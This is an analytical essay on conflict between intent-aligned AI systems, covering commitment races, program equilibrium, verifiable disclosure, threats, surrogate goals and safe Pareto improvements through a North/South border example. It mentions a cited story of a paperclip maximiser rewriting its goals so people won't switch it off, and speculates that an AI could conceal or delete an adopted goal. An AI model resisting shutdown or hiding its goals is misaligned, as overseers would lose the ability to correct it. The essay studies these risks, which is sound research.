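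Hubinger's distinction leaves unclear what counts as a failure of capability robustness. A commenter on the post imagined a well-meaning AI researcher who unwittingly builds a dangerous system, and asked in what sense this researcher is not capability robust. The same question applies to loyal AIs that play Chicken for North and South and go to war because each commits to demanding 60% of the strip, which is the better bet on its evidence.

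If capability robustness means making the best choice given the available evidence, North's AI may have had it. The AI was loyal and competent, and a catastrophe happened anyway. We could instead define capability robustness as getting good results, which the AI did not, but then robustness would depend partly on luck and on what South does. Better calculation would not have prevented this war, because North's AI had already calculated correctly.

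It is unclear whether this war was unendorsed. Ministers who understood the odds might have made the same bet, in which case they approved the risk, even though both countries lost. Or they might have decided on reflection that both governments should first have built AIs that could wait and compare demands. The more alternatives the ministers consider, the more wars count as unendorsed in Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni's sense, so anyone estimating the risk of such wars would have to decide which alternatives were realistic.

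The disagreement over definitions also affects who works on the problem. Christiano prefers the narrow definition partly because the broader one includes many problems that seem less urgent and probably need very different techniques. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni want some safety researchers to work specifically on conflict. They accept that alignment research might still be the better way to reduce conflict, and that aligned assistants could later do much of the research on it. One of their proposals is a manual for the people who oversee intent-aligned AIs, with instructions for training the systems to avoid locking in bad commitments. It might also include instructions to prevent some kinds of reasoning altogether, such as reasoning about distant superintelligences.

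### When the principals want the war

This argument sets aside endorsed conflict, which the principals still want after careful thought. If North's cabinet has thought carefully and still wants to invade South, a war can start without its AI misunderstanding anything, and the cabinet would only confirm the order if consulted. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni leave out such cases because they are asking when technical work on AI systems can help. If principals endorsed every conflict between their AIs, the task would be to make sure that the principals had no motive to start one.

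On one view, a government that uses loyal AI to start a war poses an ordinary political problem, since governments started wars long before they had AI. Carlsmith (2025), in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, uses a definition that fits this view. Under it, the problem is solved if people build superintelligent AI, can use its main abilities safely, and avoid a takeover by AIs that act against their users' and designers' intentions. A totalitarian regime could meet this standard and then use its AI mainly for bad purposes. Preventing that would take the usual political remedies, such as treaties, deterrence and limits on rulers' power.

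The opposing view is that loyal AIs would make these political remedies fail. *Intent alignment should not be the goal for AGI x-risk reduction* (2022) argues that aligned AIs would pursue people's conflicting intentions far too quickly for any existing human process to settle the conflicts, so the conflicts would probably spiral out of control. The essay also argues that no AI could act as judge, because not everyone affected would consent to it. It therefore calls for democratic procedures whose outcomes people would respect, and concludes that solving intent alignment would not drastically reduce the risk of catastrophe.

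But speed alone doesn't make this a problem of endorsed conflict. Suppose North's cabinet approves a raid on one border post, and the two AIs escalate to bombing cities before anyone can stop them. The cabinet endorsed the raid but probably not the bombing, so the larger war belongs in the fault tree, under consultation that came too late. The essay is most convincing about cases like this, where people want the first step of a conflict and lose control of the rest.

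AI can also change which wars a government wants. Suppose two evenly matched rivals each expect a war to lose them the equivalent of 20% of the strip's value. Both will accept any division between 30/70 and 70/30. If drones then replace most of the soldiers and each cabinet expects to lose only 5%, the acceptable divisions shrink to those between 45/55 and 55/45. A cabinet that would once have accepted 40% now prefers to fight, although neither the value it places on the land nor its AI's loyalty has changed.

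The political view is right that making the AI more loyal would not help here, since the cabinet wants the war. But AI helped create that preference by leaving the cabinet with little to lose from a war. Others, such as families living on the strip, could lose as much as before, and the cabinet weighs their losses only as far as it cares about them. An agreement between North and South to limit their drones would be both an ordinary arms treaty and a way to prevent conflict between AIs.

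## Could aligned AIs inspect each other, bind themselves and so keep the peace?

Governments find it hard to avoid war partly because they can't prove what they know or guarantee what they will do. North's inspectors cannot read the minds of South's ministers, and a new cabinet can abandon a treaty its predecessor signed. AI systems might do better, because a developer can copy an AI, let a rival examine the copy, and write a promise into the code that controls what the AI does. If this worked reliably, loyal AIs could avoid many wars over hidden information or broken promises. They would not need to care about each other's governments, because each would be making the deal for the sake of its own.

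### Promises written into code

Suppose again that whichever of North and South attacks first wins 75% of the time, and that fighting costs each side 20 out of a prize of 100. If both attack at once, each has an even chance of winning. If neither attacks, they split the prize. Each government's AI must choose once, without seeing the other's choice. North's result comes first in each cell:

| | South holds fire | South attacks |
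|---|---|---|
| **North holds fire** | 50, 50 | 5, 55 |
| **North attacks** | 55, 5 | 30, 30 |

North gets more by attacking, whatever South does. If South doesn't attack, North gets 55 by attacking instead of 50. If South attacks, North gets 30 instead of 5. The same is true for South, so both attack and get 30 each, although they would have had 50 each if neither had attacked. Game theorists call this a Prisoner's Dilemma.

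*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) shows how players that are computer programs can avoid fighting. Each government submits a program to choose for it, and each program can read the other's text before it acts. Suppose both submit this one: "If the other program is identical to this one, hold fire. Otherwise attack." The two programs match, so both hold fire and each side gets 50. If South submits anything else, North's program attacks and South gets at most 30. Neither government can gain by changing only its own program, so the pair is what Tennenholtz calls a program equilibrium.

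However, the programs have to be exact copies. If South's programmers express the same rule in different words, North's program attacks. For this reason, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer call Tennenholtz's equilibria "very brittle" in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*.

A sturdier program would respond to what the other program does, however it is written: "Search for a proof that the other program will hold fire against this one. If the search succeeds, hold fire. Otherwise attack." It attacks a program that always attacks, because it finds no such proof, and holds fire against one that always holds fire, because the proof is easy to find. But two programs of this kind seem to be stuck when they meet, because each will hold fire only if it can first prove that the other will.

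Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, resolves this circularity. If a system of logic can prove the statement "if there is a proof of P, then P is true", then it can also prove P. Let P be "both programs hold fire". If there is a proof of P, each program will find it and hold fire, which makes P true. The system can prove this, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove P. Both programs find the proof and hold fire, and each side gets 50. South can't do better with another program, because North's holds fire only against programs that provably do the same. In practice, a program has to stop searching eventually, and if both stop before they find the proof, they attack.

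*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) uses simulation instead of proof. Its program holds fire with a small probability, say 5%, and otherwise runs the other program to see what it would do, then does the same. If both sides use this program, each run can start another, and with a 5% chance of stopping at each step, the chain lasts 20 steps on average. The last program in the chain holds fire, so the one that ran it does too, and so on back to the start. Against a South that always attacks, North's program holds fire 5% of the time. South then averages 0.05 × 55 + 0.95 × 30 = 31.25, much less than the 50 it could have had by holding fire.

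Tennenholtz also proved that programs can sustain any outcome the players could reach by choosing their actions independently, provided each player gets at least what it could secure if all the others tried to keep its payoff as low as possible. Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010), in *A commitment folk theorem*, extended this for two players to outcomes that require a shared lottery. In one of their games, each side can fight or give up. If both fight, each gets 2. If only one fights, it gets 10 and the other gets nothing. If both give up, neither gets anything. No pair of choices gives both sides more than 2, but if they toss a coin to decide who gives up, each gets 5 on average.

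Two AIs could run such a lottery without a referee. Each secretly picks heads or tails, and North wins if the picks match. Either AI can guarantee even odds by picking at random, whatever the other picks. Binding code would then make the loser honour the result.

Kalai and colleagues also give an example with human delegates. Each spouse in a divorce can hire a tough lawyer, who is always aggressive, or a flexible one, who cooperates only with another flexible lawyer. The flexible lawyer never does worse for the client than the tough one and sometimes does better, so both spouses have reason to hire one. A government could choose a flexible AI for the same reason, and the AI would still be fully loyal to it.

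Promises that depend on other promises need careful drafting. If two shops each advertise that they will undercut the other by $50, no pair of prices satisfies both. Kalai and colleagues avoid this problem by making each promise depend on the text of the other rather than on the action that results from it.

These theorems show that peaceful outcomes are available, but not that AIs would choose them. Two programs that always attack are also in equilibrium, since neither government gains by being the only one to switch to peace. There are also many peaceful equilibria. North would prefer one that gives it 60% of the strip and South one that gives North 40%, so the AIs would still have to bargain over which to use.

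### Proving strength without revealing secrets

Binding promises may not keep the peace if North demands too much because it doesn't know how strong South is. But if South can prove how strong it is, it may have a reason to do so even when it is fairly weak.

Suppose South's army is strong enough to get it 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the strip in negotiations, and North considers the four equally likely. If South's AI stays silent about the army's strength, North offers the average, 25%. If South could get 40%, it will therefore prove its strength. North then knows that a silent South could get only 10%, 20% or 30%, so it offers 20%. Now South will also prove its strength if it could get 30%, which lowers North's offer to a silent South to 15%. South will then do the same if it could get 20%, and only the weakest South has nothing to gain from proving its strength. Clifton calls this the unraveling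 argument. Economists first used it to explain why sellers who can prove the quality of their goods will do so.

The argument depends on North treating silence as a sign of weakness. If North thinks there is a 50% chance that South has no way to prove anything, silence is less suspicious. North would then offer a silent South about 22%, and a South that deserved 10% or 20% could stay silent and be mistaken for one that had no way to prove anything.

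An AI might also run tests in private and show only the best results. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) models a sender who publicly commits to one test, then can secretly run more and choose which results to reveal. If the receiver is uncertain enough about how many extra tests the sender can run, and the sender could gain by hiding results, the sender loses some of the benefit of its public commitment. If South shows North an impressive exercise, North may reasonably wonder how many failed ones came before it.

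Sometimes one side can't prove its strength without exposing a weakness. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives an example with two rival countries, North and South. South has a weak point in one of two places, and an inspection of its army would also show North which one. Suppose that in a sneak attack on the right place, North would gain 10 and South would lose 30, while in an attack on the wrong place, North would lose 15. If North has to guess, it loses 2.5 on average, so it doesn't attack. After an inspection, it would know where to strike. A strong South may therefore refuse inspection, and North may then make a demand that only a weak South would accept. The strong South rejects it and they go to war, even though South could have proved its strength.

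DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution is to make disclosure conditional. South's AI reveals its secrets only if North's AI is running a program that will reveal its own, carry out the agreed settlement and leave the weak point alone. If North submits a different program, South tells it nothing and punishes it. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that when AIs can do this, an equilibrium without waste is always available. (If South could prove its strength while hiding the weak point, ordinary disclosure might be enough.)

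To inspect each other, the AIs could put copies of themselves into a secure box. The copies would read each other's full code, including the secrets, but could not act outside the box. They would report to the original AIs only what both sides had agreed to share. If a copy tried to send out anything else, the box would delete its contents. Both sides would have to trust the box, but they wouldn't need a third party to judge the dispute.

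DiGiovanni and Clifton also describe a program that does this without requiring exact copies. Like Oesterheld's, it sometimes cooperates unconditionally, so a cheater can exploit it a little. If it has a 1% chance of cooperating unconditionally at each step and the most anyone can win is 100, their theorem limits the average gain from cheating to about 2.

### A successor bound by a treaty

Clifton describes another possibility, sometimes called a value handshake. North's and South's AIs could together build a new AI whose goal is to carry out their treaty, instead of promising to keep it themselves. The new AI might command both drone fleets, patrol the agreed border and divide the income from the strip.

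The joint system could solve the problem of a rival whose power is growing. South may be unable to promise credibly that it won't use the larger army it will have in ten years, but if the system controls that army, South's future wishes matter less. The system could also enforce the result of a coin toss over a holy site.

The handover would be dangerous, though. If North gives up its drones a day before South does, South could attack during that day. The two sides could transfer a few drones at a time, so that neither gains much from stopping halfway. Each would also have to check that the other had not hidden a second fleet or slipped a loophole into the new system's code. So the AIs would need to be fairly good at inspecting each other before they could safely build a successor that reduced the need for it.

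### How good the inspection has to be

When DiGiovanni and Clifton described conditional disclosure, they noted that neither existing AI systems nor human institutions were transparent enough to use it. North could also show South a peaceful program and install a different one on its drones. Modern AI systems are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on a vast collection of numbers, so a commitment may not appear as a readable line of code. DiGiovanni and Clifton doubt that AIs from different developers would understand each other's commitments unless the developers had planned for it.

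*Commitment and Observability in Games* (1995) examines a game in which one player moves first and the other sees the move imperfectly. It finds that even slight noise removes the first player's advantage from committing. This could affect a treaty too. Suppose North secretly installs either an honest AI or one that will cheat, and South's inspectors identify it correctly 99% of the time. If South is sure that North will be honest, it will dismiss a bad report as a mistake. But then North can cheat and get away with it, so South cannot be sure that North will be honest.

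South will act on a bad report only if North sometimes cheats. Suppose South gets 50 from trusting an honest North, 5 from trusting a cheat, and 30 from arming itself. After a bad report, it should arm if the chance that North cheated is at least 4/9. With inspections this accurate, the chance reaches 4/9 when North cheats in about one treaty in 125. In this example, very good inspection could therefore keep cheating rare, but South could not trust North completely.

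Some things may also take too many resources to verify. Clifton suggests that a complex AI's willingness to fight might depend on so many things that inspectors could discover it only by simulating the AI in a huge range of situations. The simulations would have to use fewer resources than the war they were meant to prevent, and the inspected side would have to accept what they revealed.

### Why better tools might not mean fewer wars

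The first AIs able to fight a war may not yet be able to make deals of this kind, and Clifton worries that a side that pauses to develop this ability would lose ground. If North spends a year making its AI transparent while South builds drones, North's chance of winning a war might fall from 50% to 35%. In a war over something worth 100 that costs North 20 to fight, North's expected payoff would then fall from 30 to 15, so South could push it into a much worse settlement. Both would be safer if they did the transparency work together, but each would have to trust the other not to build drones in the meantime.

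Partial progress could make things worse. Suppose North can install a device that forces its AI to carry out a threat, but the device works only some of the time. North demands a concession worth 20 and threatens South's power grid. If the threat is carried out, North would lose 15 and South would lose either 100 or 40. South knows which, but North considers them equally likely. South gives in if its expected loss from refusing is more than 20.

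| Chance that the device works | What happens | Average loss from executed threats |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | South would always refuse, so North makes no threat | 0 |
| 40% | South gives in if the harm would be 100 and refuses if it would be 40 | 11 |
| 90% | South always gives in | 0 |

In the middle row, North makes the threat because it gains 7 on average by doing so. There is a 50% chance that South refuses and then a 40% chance that the device works, so the grid has a 20% chance of going down. If it did, the two sides would lose 55 between them, which makes their average combined loss 11. Raising the device's chance of working from 10% to 40% has made a harmless situation dangerous. A further improvement would prevent the destruction, but South would then give in to extortion every time, unless it could bind itself to refuse.

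Clifton reports that some of the Center on Long-Term Risk's unpublished modelling also found that more credible commitments can increase overall losses. Research on credibility may still be worthwhile, but researchers should ask which promises a new method makes credible, because helping AIs prove they won't attack is safer than helping them prove they will.

Even with perfect credibility, two AIs could make incompatible commitments, such as binding demands for 60% of the strip each. Clifton's partial remedy is for each AI to promise that if their demands clash, it will try a second way of settling the dispute, and if that fails, a third. This works only if both include such a fallback before they commit, and if the fallback is not so generous that it encourages higher opening demands.

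### Could aligned assistants solve the problem for us?

The proposal to solve alignment first and leave bargaining to loyal assistants has become more attractive as AI has taken over more research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed without human help 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them, up from 23% in March. If progress continues, AI might later do in a few days the work on bargaining theory that would take people a year today. People would also know by then what the AIs were like, rather than having to guess.

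But the same agents are much better at some tasks than others. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software*, reports that they failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving the software that runs finished models. Researchers can check whether an answer is right in both kinds of work. Advice about whether to make an irreversible demand of a rival superpower is much harder to check, because nobody can repeat the crisis many times to see how often it leads to war.

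Developers would therefore have to rely partly on human judgement to train AIs to give such advice, and most people have never thought hard about commitments between machines. If North's ministers give high ratings to advice that sounds firm, their AI may learn to recommend firmness and could then help design a successor with the same habit. The AI could be loyal to North and still start with a poor way of working out what is best for it. This objection is weaker if AIs can detect flaws in their own training, but they would have to do so before advising anyone to do something irreversible.

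Paul Christiano has suggested a broader reason for optimism, which is that intent alignment is a step towards separating competition from deliberation. People could leave the competition to loyal AIs, which would earn money, defend them and fight if necessary. Meanwhile, people could take their time to learn, argue and decide what they want, and later tell the AIs how to use the resources gained. Misaligned AIs would ruin this plan, because their own goals would shape the future while people were still thinking.

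The plan requires AIs that can shield people from the effects of the competition, so a catastrophic war would defeat it. Timing is also a problem, as Christiano acknowledges. North and South don't know today which of them will be stronger in ten years, so both might sign a treaty that protects whichever turns out to be weaker. If they spend those years deliberating while their AIs compete, North may pull far ahead and lose its reason to sign. Rushing to sign now would sacrifice some of the deliberation that the plan was meant to protect. South's AI might also use the ten years to persuade North's ministers to want something else, which North's loyal AI would then pursue.

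### The race to commit

Leaving bargaining to assistants is most dangerous if they have a reason to stop thinking early. Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The Commitment Races problem* that they might. An agent that cares only about future consequences will threaten others whenever it expects them to give in. It will also give in to a threat that is already irreversible, since resisting would only make things worse. Kokotajlo calls such agents both bullies and cowards, and each wants to commit before the others do.

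An agent counts as first here if it committed before it learned what the other had done, even if the other committed at an earlier date. If North's AI studies South's and discovers that it will never accept less than 60%, North's best reply is to take 40%. North might have done better by binding itself before it looked. The AIs would collectively benefit from learning more about the world and each other, but each has an incentive to cut its own learning short. A loyal assistant has this incentive too, because it is trying to get a good deal for its principal.

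In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs each resolve to resist bullying and punish it heavily, but they define bullying slightly differently because they use different standards of fairness. Both standards are respectable formulas for dividing the benefits of a deal. One AI uses the Nash bargaining solution, which makes the product of the two sides' gains as large as possible. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have hoped for.

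The two formulas can clash. Suppose war would leave both sides with nothing, and North has no use for more than half of the strip, while South could use all of it. The Nash solution gives each side 50%, which makes the product of their shares as large as possible (50 × 50 = 2,500). The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives North a third and South two thirds, so that each gets two thirds of the most it could have used. If North's AI has sworn to punish anyone who demands more than the Nash solution allows, and South's has sworn the same about the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, each will regard the other as a bully and they will go to war, even though neither set out to be greedy.

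Kokotajlo considers the objection that serious threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people. One reply is that people can't easily make a lifelong vow of revenge at will, whereas an AI could do so by changing its code. AIs might also be harder to retaliate against, so they would have less reason to hold back. Kokotajlo doesn't think disaster is the default outcome and isn't sure the problem is big, but warns that an AI with good values could get into so many of these fights that we would wish we had built a paperclip maximiser.

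*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) defends the opposite view ("ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence). It argues that the AIs don't need to hurry, because each can refuse to look at its rival's commitment until it has thought carefully and made its own. Each can also include a limited punishment in its commitment instead of total war. Suppose two AIs are dividing a pie and each demands 51%. Each destroys anything the other takes beyond 49%, plus another half a point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. Both end up with 47%, which is wasteful but not catastrophic.

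Under this rule, both AIs lose more when their demands are further apart. If both demanded 60%, the same arithmetic would leave each with 20%. The essay assumes that superintelligent AIs would predict each other well enough to avoid clashes this large. That is plausible for mature systems, but less so for the first ones that governments put in charge of a border.

The rule's author soon found what may be a fatal flaw in it. An AI could add an exception and give in to any rival that had made itself immovable before it could have known about the exception. This seems harmless, because the exception cannot encourage rivals who don't know about it. But if AIs tend to reason this way, making oneself immovable early may be an advantage after all, and the race to do so begins again. The author still thinks the rule could stop small clashes from turning into large ones.

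Some of the work, such as choosing the ideal formula for dividing a border strip, can safely wait for better assistants, because a loyal AI will probably understand the mathematics better than its principals do. It is riskier to wait before deciding which commitments the first capable AIs may make, because a bad one could bind every later system. Christiano, who is otherwise fairly optimistic, has leaned towards restricting some kinds of binding commitment that AI would make easier. North and South could, for example, require a delay before any AI's commitment takes effect, so that each side could withdraw a demand that clashed with the other's. The AIs might then compete over who withdrew first, but their governments would have some time to stop them.

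## Does loyalty to a principal make threats more dangerous?

Suppose North's AI demands a payment of 30 from South and threatens to shut down South's power grid if South refuses. A shutdown would cost South 100. It would also cost North 5, because North would use up a cyberweapon and lose some trade.

Once South has refused, North loses 5 by shutting down the grid and nothing by dropping the threat, so an AI with North's goals will drop it. South's AI can predict this, so it refuses.

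North can fix this by deploying an AI that has to shut down the grid after a refusal, even though North would by then prefer it not to. South must now choose between losing 30 and losing 100, so it pays. But South can bind its AI too, by making it unable to pay. North's result comes first in each cell:

| | South's AI can pay | South's AI can never pay |
|---|---|---|
| **North's AI can drop the threat** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
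| **North's AI must carry it out** | 30, −30 | −5, −100 |

If North learns in time that South cannot pay, it makes no threat, because threatening would give it −5 and not threatening gives it 0. The grid goes down only if both sides have bound their AIs, and each may have had a good reason to. North expects to gain from binding its AI if it thinks the chance that South can't pay is below 30/35, or about 86%. If South thinks there is an 80% chance that North will notice its commitment in time, it expects to lose 0.2 × 100 = 20 by refusing and 30 by paying. South therefore commits and accepts a 20% risk of losing its grid.

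Clifton also blames private information for threats being carried out, as when North doesn't know how much a shutdown would hurt South. Neither cause requires an AI to disobey anyone.

### What threats are aimed at

Loyalty may still affect how much harm a threat does if it is carried out. A threatener looks for something the target badly wants to keep. If South's AI wants what South's people want, the threatener could go after their electricity or their lives. If the AI only wants paperclips, the threatener would go after those, and carrying out the threat might not hurt anybody.

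Tobias Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (2017) argues that if an AI has learned human preferences, other AIs may try to extort resources from it by threatening to violate those preferences as effectively as possible, for example by killing people. Baumann treats this as a security problem to solve and doesn't conclude that alignment makes the world more dangerous overall.

*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) includes a story about a paperclip maximiser that rewrites its goals to include human welfare, so that people won't switch it off. It then realises that blackmailers could control it by threatening to kill people or destroy paperclips. Before the change, only threats to paperclips would have worked.

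But a loyal AI doesn't give North anything new to threaten. South's ministers cared about the grid before they had any AI, and North could have threatened them directly. Loyalty changes what North would threaten only if we compare a loyal AI with a misaligned one that controls whatever North wants. Suppose a misaligned AI has seized South's treasury, and North threatens to melt the AI's paperclips. If North carries out 20% of its threats, South's people lose nothing from threats against the paperclips, but would lose an average of 20 from threats against the grid. However, they have already lost the treasury, and if the AI seized everything else, they would have little left for anyone to threaten.

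How much this matters depends partly on ethical views. Baumann's main concern is suffering on a vast scale. Someone who thinks such suffering is far worse than extinction may worry more about an AI that others can blackmail by threatening to torture people than about one that ignores people. For most other people, an aligned AI's vulnerability to such threats is a poor reason to prefer a misaligned one.

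Misaligned AIs can also hold people hostage. If North's AI has its own aims and South's is loyal, North's AI can threaten South's people without caring what happens to them. A humane principal might restrain a loyal AI. Suppose North's cabinet counts harm to South's people at a tenth of its full weight. If the grid were shut down, North would then lose 15 instead of 5, so it would bind its AI only if it thought the chance of refusal was below 30/45, or about 67%. A misaligned AI that gave this harm no weight, but otherwise had the same payoffs, would bind itself at any chance up to 86%. A spiteful cabinet would be worse than either. Even two misaligned AIs that threaten only each other's factories could kill the people who live nearby.

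South could tell its loyal AI to refuse all extortion. This works if North finds out before it commits, and if North can't frighten the ministers into cancelling the order. The AI would also have to recognise extortion, which Baumann thinks is hard to distinguish from ordinary trade. For example, if North says it will stop selling gas unless South pays more, that could be a threat or a price rise. Baumann also warns that threateners might punish those who refuse, to discourage others from adopting the same policy. In South's case, the punishment would fall on the things it really values.

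Misaligned AIs can also refuse to give in to threats. In the story by Miller and colleagues, a misaligned AI makes itself hate giving in to blackmail and convinces potential blackmailers that it has done so. I think the claim about what threats are aimed at is right about the harm done when a particular threat is carried out, but we can infer little from it about how many threats AIs would make or carry out.

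### Giving threateners something harmless to aim at

South could instead change what North threatens by adopting a new goal. Baumann's example is a strong wish to prevent anyone from making a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed this idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Baumann's post introduced the name "surrogate goal".

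Suppose South gives its AI this goal and has it treat the sphere as a loss of 100, the same as losing the grid. Making the sphere would cost North 4. North can now demand 30 and threaten to make the sphere, and South's AI will pay or refuse just as it would if North had threatened the grid. If South's AI refuses and North carries out the threat, North spends 4 on the sphere and South keeps its grid. In the earlier example, where South had a 20% chance of losing its grid, its average loss falls from 20 to 0.

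The surrogate goal doesn't stop extortion. If South's AI would have paid to save the grid, it will also pay to prevent the sphere, and South still loses 30. Baumann therefore sees surrogate goals as one defence to combine with others.

For the plan to work, North has to believe that South's AI cares about spheres. But people usually infer what someone values from what they do, and South doesn't want its AI to waste money patrolling platinum mines. *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* (2018), also by Baumann, describes this tension. It also points out that threateners often judge their targets by what similar targets care about. In a fist fight, nobody will believe you mind a tap on the chest more than a punch in the face. South could try to solve both problems by letting North inspect its AI. South should do this before adding the goal, because afterwards the AI would have a reason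 to keep its dislike of spheres secret.

North must also gain nothing by ignoring the surrogate goal and threatening the grid anyway, which is why the sphere costs North slightly less than a shutdown. But North may know something about its costs that South doesn't. Baumann (2019) set out to model this problem in *Surrogate goals and private information*. If North already has access to the grid's computers, a shutdown might cost it only 3, and it would rather threaten a shutdown than a sphere that costs 4. South could choose a sphere that costs 2, but that would make threats against South more attractive.

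Finally, the surrogate goal mustn't make South easier to threaten. Suppose other countries would punish North for shutting down the grid, so that North would lose 20 by doing it. North would then bind its AI only if it thought the chance of refusal was below 30/50, or 60%. Nobody would punish North for making a sphere, so with the surrogate goal North would threaten South whenever it thought the chance of refusal was below 30/34, or 88%. South would face more threats and probably give in more often. Baumann suggests choosing a surrogate goal that becomes easier or harder to threaten in the same circumstances as the original one.

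A sphere can't substitute for every threat. If shutting down the grid would also disable South's radar, North may want to do it for military reasons. North might also threaten the grid and the sphere together to put more pressure on South. Baumann's partial answer to this second problem is to have the AI care about the sphere's size, so that a threatener who wants more pressure can threaten to make a bigger one.

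Eliezer Yudkowsky, who independently proposed a similar idea, objected that the AI might not keep its new goal. Once it really hates spheres, it has the same reason to protect itself from threats about spheres as it once had for threats against the grid. It might delete the goal or add another surrogate goal on top. Baumann thinks the AI could avoid this by committing not to change its goals again, but admits it isn't clear how to build such a commitment.

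In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tried to give language models a surrogate goal of preventing people from burning money. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally costly surrogate threat. In one of them, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a place in its directory. The company threatens to spend money spreading rumours about the restaurant in the ordinary version, and to burn the same amount in the surrogate version.

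Simply explaining the goal to a model worked poorly, but a three-step method worked much better. The model first decided whether a scenario contained a surrogate threat, then translated it into the ordinary threat, and then answered the translation in a fresh conversation that didn't mention surrogate goals. Training a model on examples worked about as well but had more side effects. In 1,216 situations where people might burn money for other reasons, the three-step method changed the models' behaviour by about 1–5%, compared with about 9% for the trained models.

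These results show that a developer can get a model to treat the two kinds of threat almost alike. The tests didn't include a threatener that had to believe in the surrogate goal or choose which threat to make. The models, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, are also several generations old. In early trials, strong models often gave in to completely pointless threats as much as to real ones, so Oesterheld and colleagues had to tell them not to give in to the pointless ones.

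### Safe Pareto improvements

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) generalise the idea in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*. They assume that each delegate's incentives don't conflict with its principal's, so their theory is about loyal AIs. The principals don't know how their delegates will play and may not even be able to estimate the odds, so they look for new instructions that would help them no matter what the delegates would have done under the original ones.

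Let Π(G) be the outcome when the delegates play game G, and let u<sub>i</sub> be the payoff to principal i. A game G′ is a safe Pareto improvement on G if

u<sub>i</sub>(Π(G′)) ≥ u<sub>i</sub>(Π(G)) for every principal i, with certainty.

In the main example, two countries, North and South, want the same oil-rich desert. Each can demand the desert or leave it to the other, and can send an army or only its leader. If one country sends an army and the other doesn't, the first gets 5 and the second gets −5. Sending an army is better whatever the other country does, so both delegates will send one. If both also demand the desert, there is a war.

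The cabinets can instead tell their AIs to send only leaders, but to treat a clash between leaders as if it were as bad as war. North's result comes first:

| Choices | With armies | Leaders only: value in the AIs' instructions | Leaders only: what the countries get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only North demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only South demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
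| Neither demands | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The AIs face the same numbers as before, so they should make the same choices. The only change is that each country gets 1 instead of −3 when the AIs would have gone to war. For example, if each AI would demand the desert a quarter of the time, they would have gone to war one time in sixteen, and the new instructions would raise each country's average result from 0.75 to 1. The cabinets don't need to know these odds to see that the new instructions can't make either country worse off.

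The result depends on the assumption that the delegates never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and that removing such options doesn't change how they play. It also depends on the delegates playing two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the options and the scale of the payoffs. Each cabinet must also make its new instructions conditional on the other's, as in program equilibrium. Otherwise, one country could send an army against the other's leader.

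One side can sometimes make a safe Pareto improvement alone, and a surrogate goal is roughly an example. But Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that, under their assumptions, deciding whether such an improvement exists is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every large game. The problem becomes much easier if the principals can invent new options for their delegates and decide what each combination of options will mean.

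*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) adds payments between the players. In its version of Chicken, each driver gets −9 if they crash and 3 if both swerve. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 5. The second driver can also concede completely, which gives the first driver 8 and the second 0, but the second driver would always rather swerve.

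The drivers agree to choose "dare" or "swerve" on paper and let the result determine what they do on the road. If only the first driver writes "dare", the second concedes and receives a payment of 3, so they get 5 and 3. If both write "dare", they crash with probability 5/12 and otherwise swerve, which gives each −2 on average. Every payoff moves halfway to 5, so the drivers have the same incentives as before and neither can end up worse off. They still sometimes crash, because daring on paper must remain risky. In randomly generated games, Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that payments made safe Pareto improvements substantially more common and more valuable.

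*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni et al., 2024) describes AIs that bargain as they normally would and renegotiate only if their demands clash. Suppose one AI demands half of the influence over a future superintelligence, while another demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if refused. They could agree in advance that if neither backs down, both may try to seize power, but without the device. Their demands would stay the same, and the result would still be dangerous, but less so than doomsday.

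### Why the safe option might not be safe

People may take bigger risks when failure would hurt them less. In the desert example, a cabinet that expects the new instructions to apply would do best with an AI that always demands the desert. The cabinet would get 2 if the other side refrained and 1 if it didn't, instead of 1 and 0. It might then train a more aggressive AI before signing the agreement. If the other country refused to sign, that AI would face a real army.

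Surrogate goals have the same problem. Once North threatens to create spheres instead of threatening the grid, South's ministers might tell their AI never to give in, because carrying out the threat would no longer hurt anyone in South. But North would then have a reason to threaten the grid again.

DiGiovanni considers two conditions that could rule this out. Under participation independence, an AI makes the same demands as it would if its rival hadn't joined the agreement. Joining therefore doesn't weaken the rival's bargaining position. Under foreknowledge independence, the AI makes the same demands as it would have if it had known beforehand that its rival wouldn't join. For example, an AI that expects its rival to join might decide to demand 60% whether or not the rival does. If it would have demanded only 50% had it known the rival wouldn't join, it meets the first condition but not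 the second. DiGiovanni is unsure whether the second condition is necessary.

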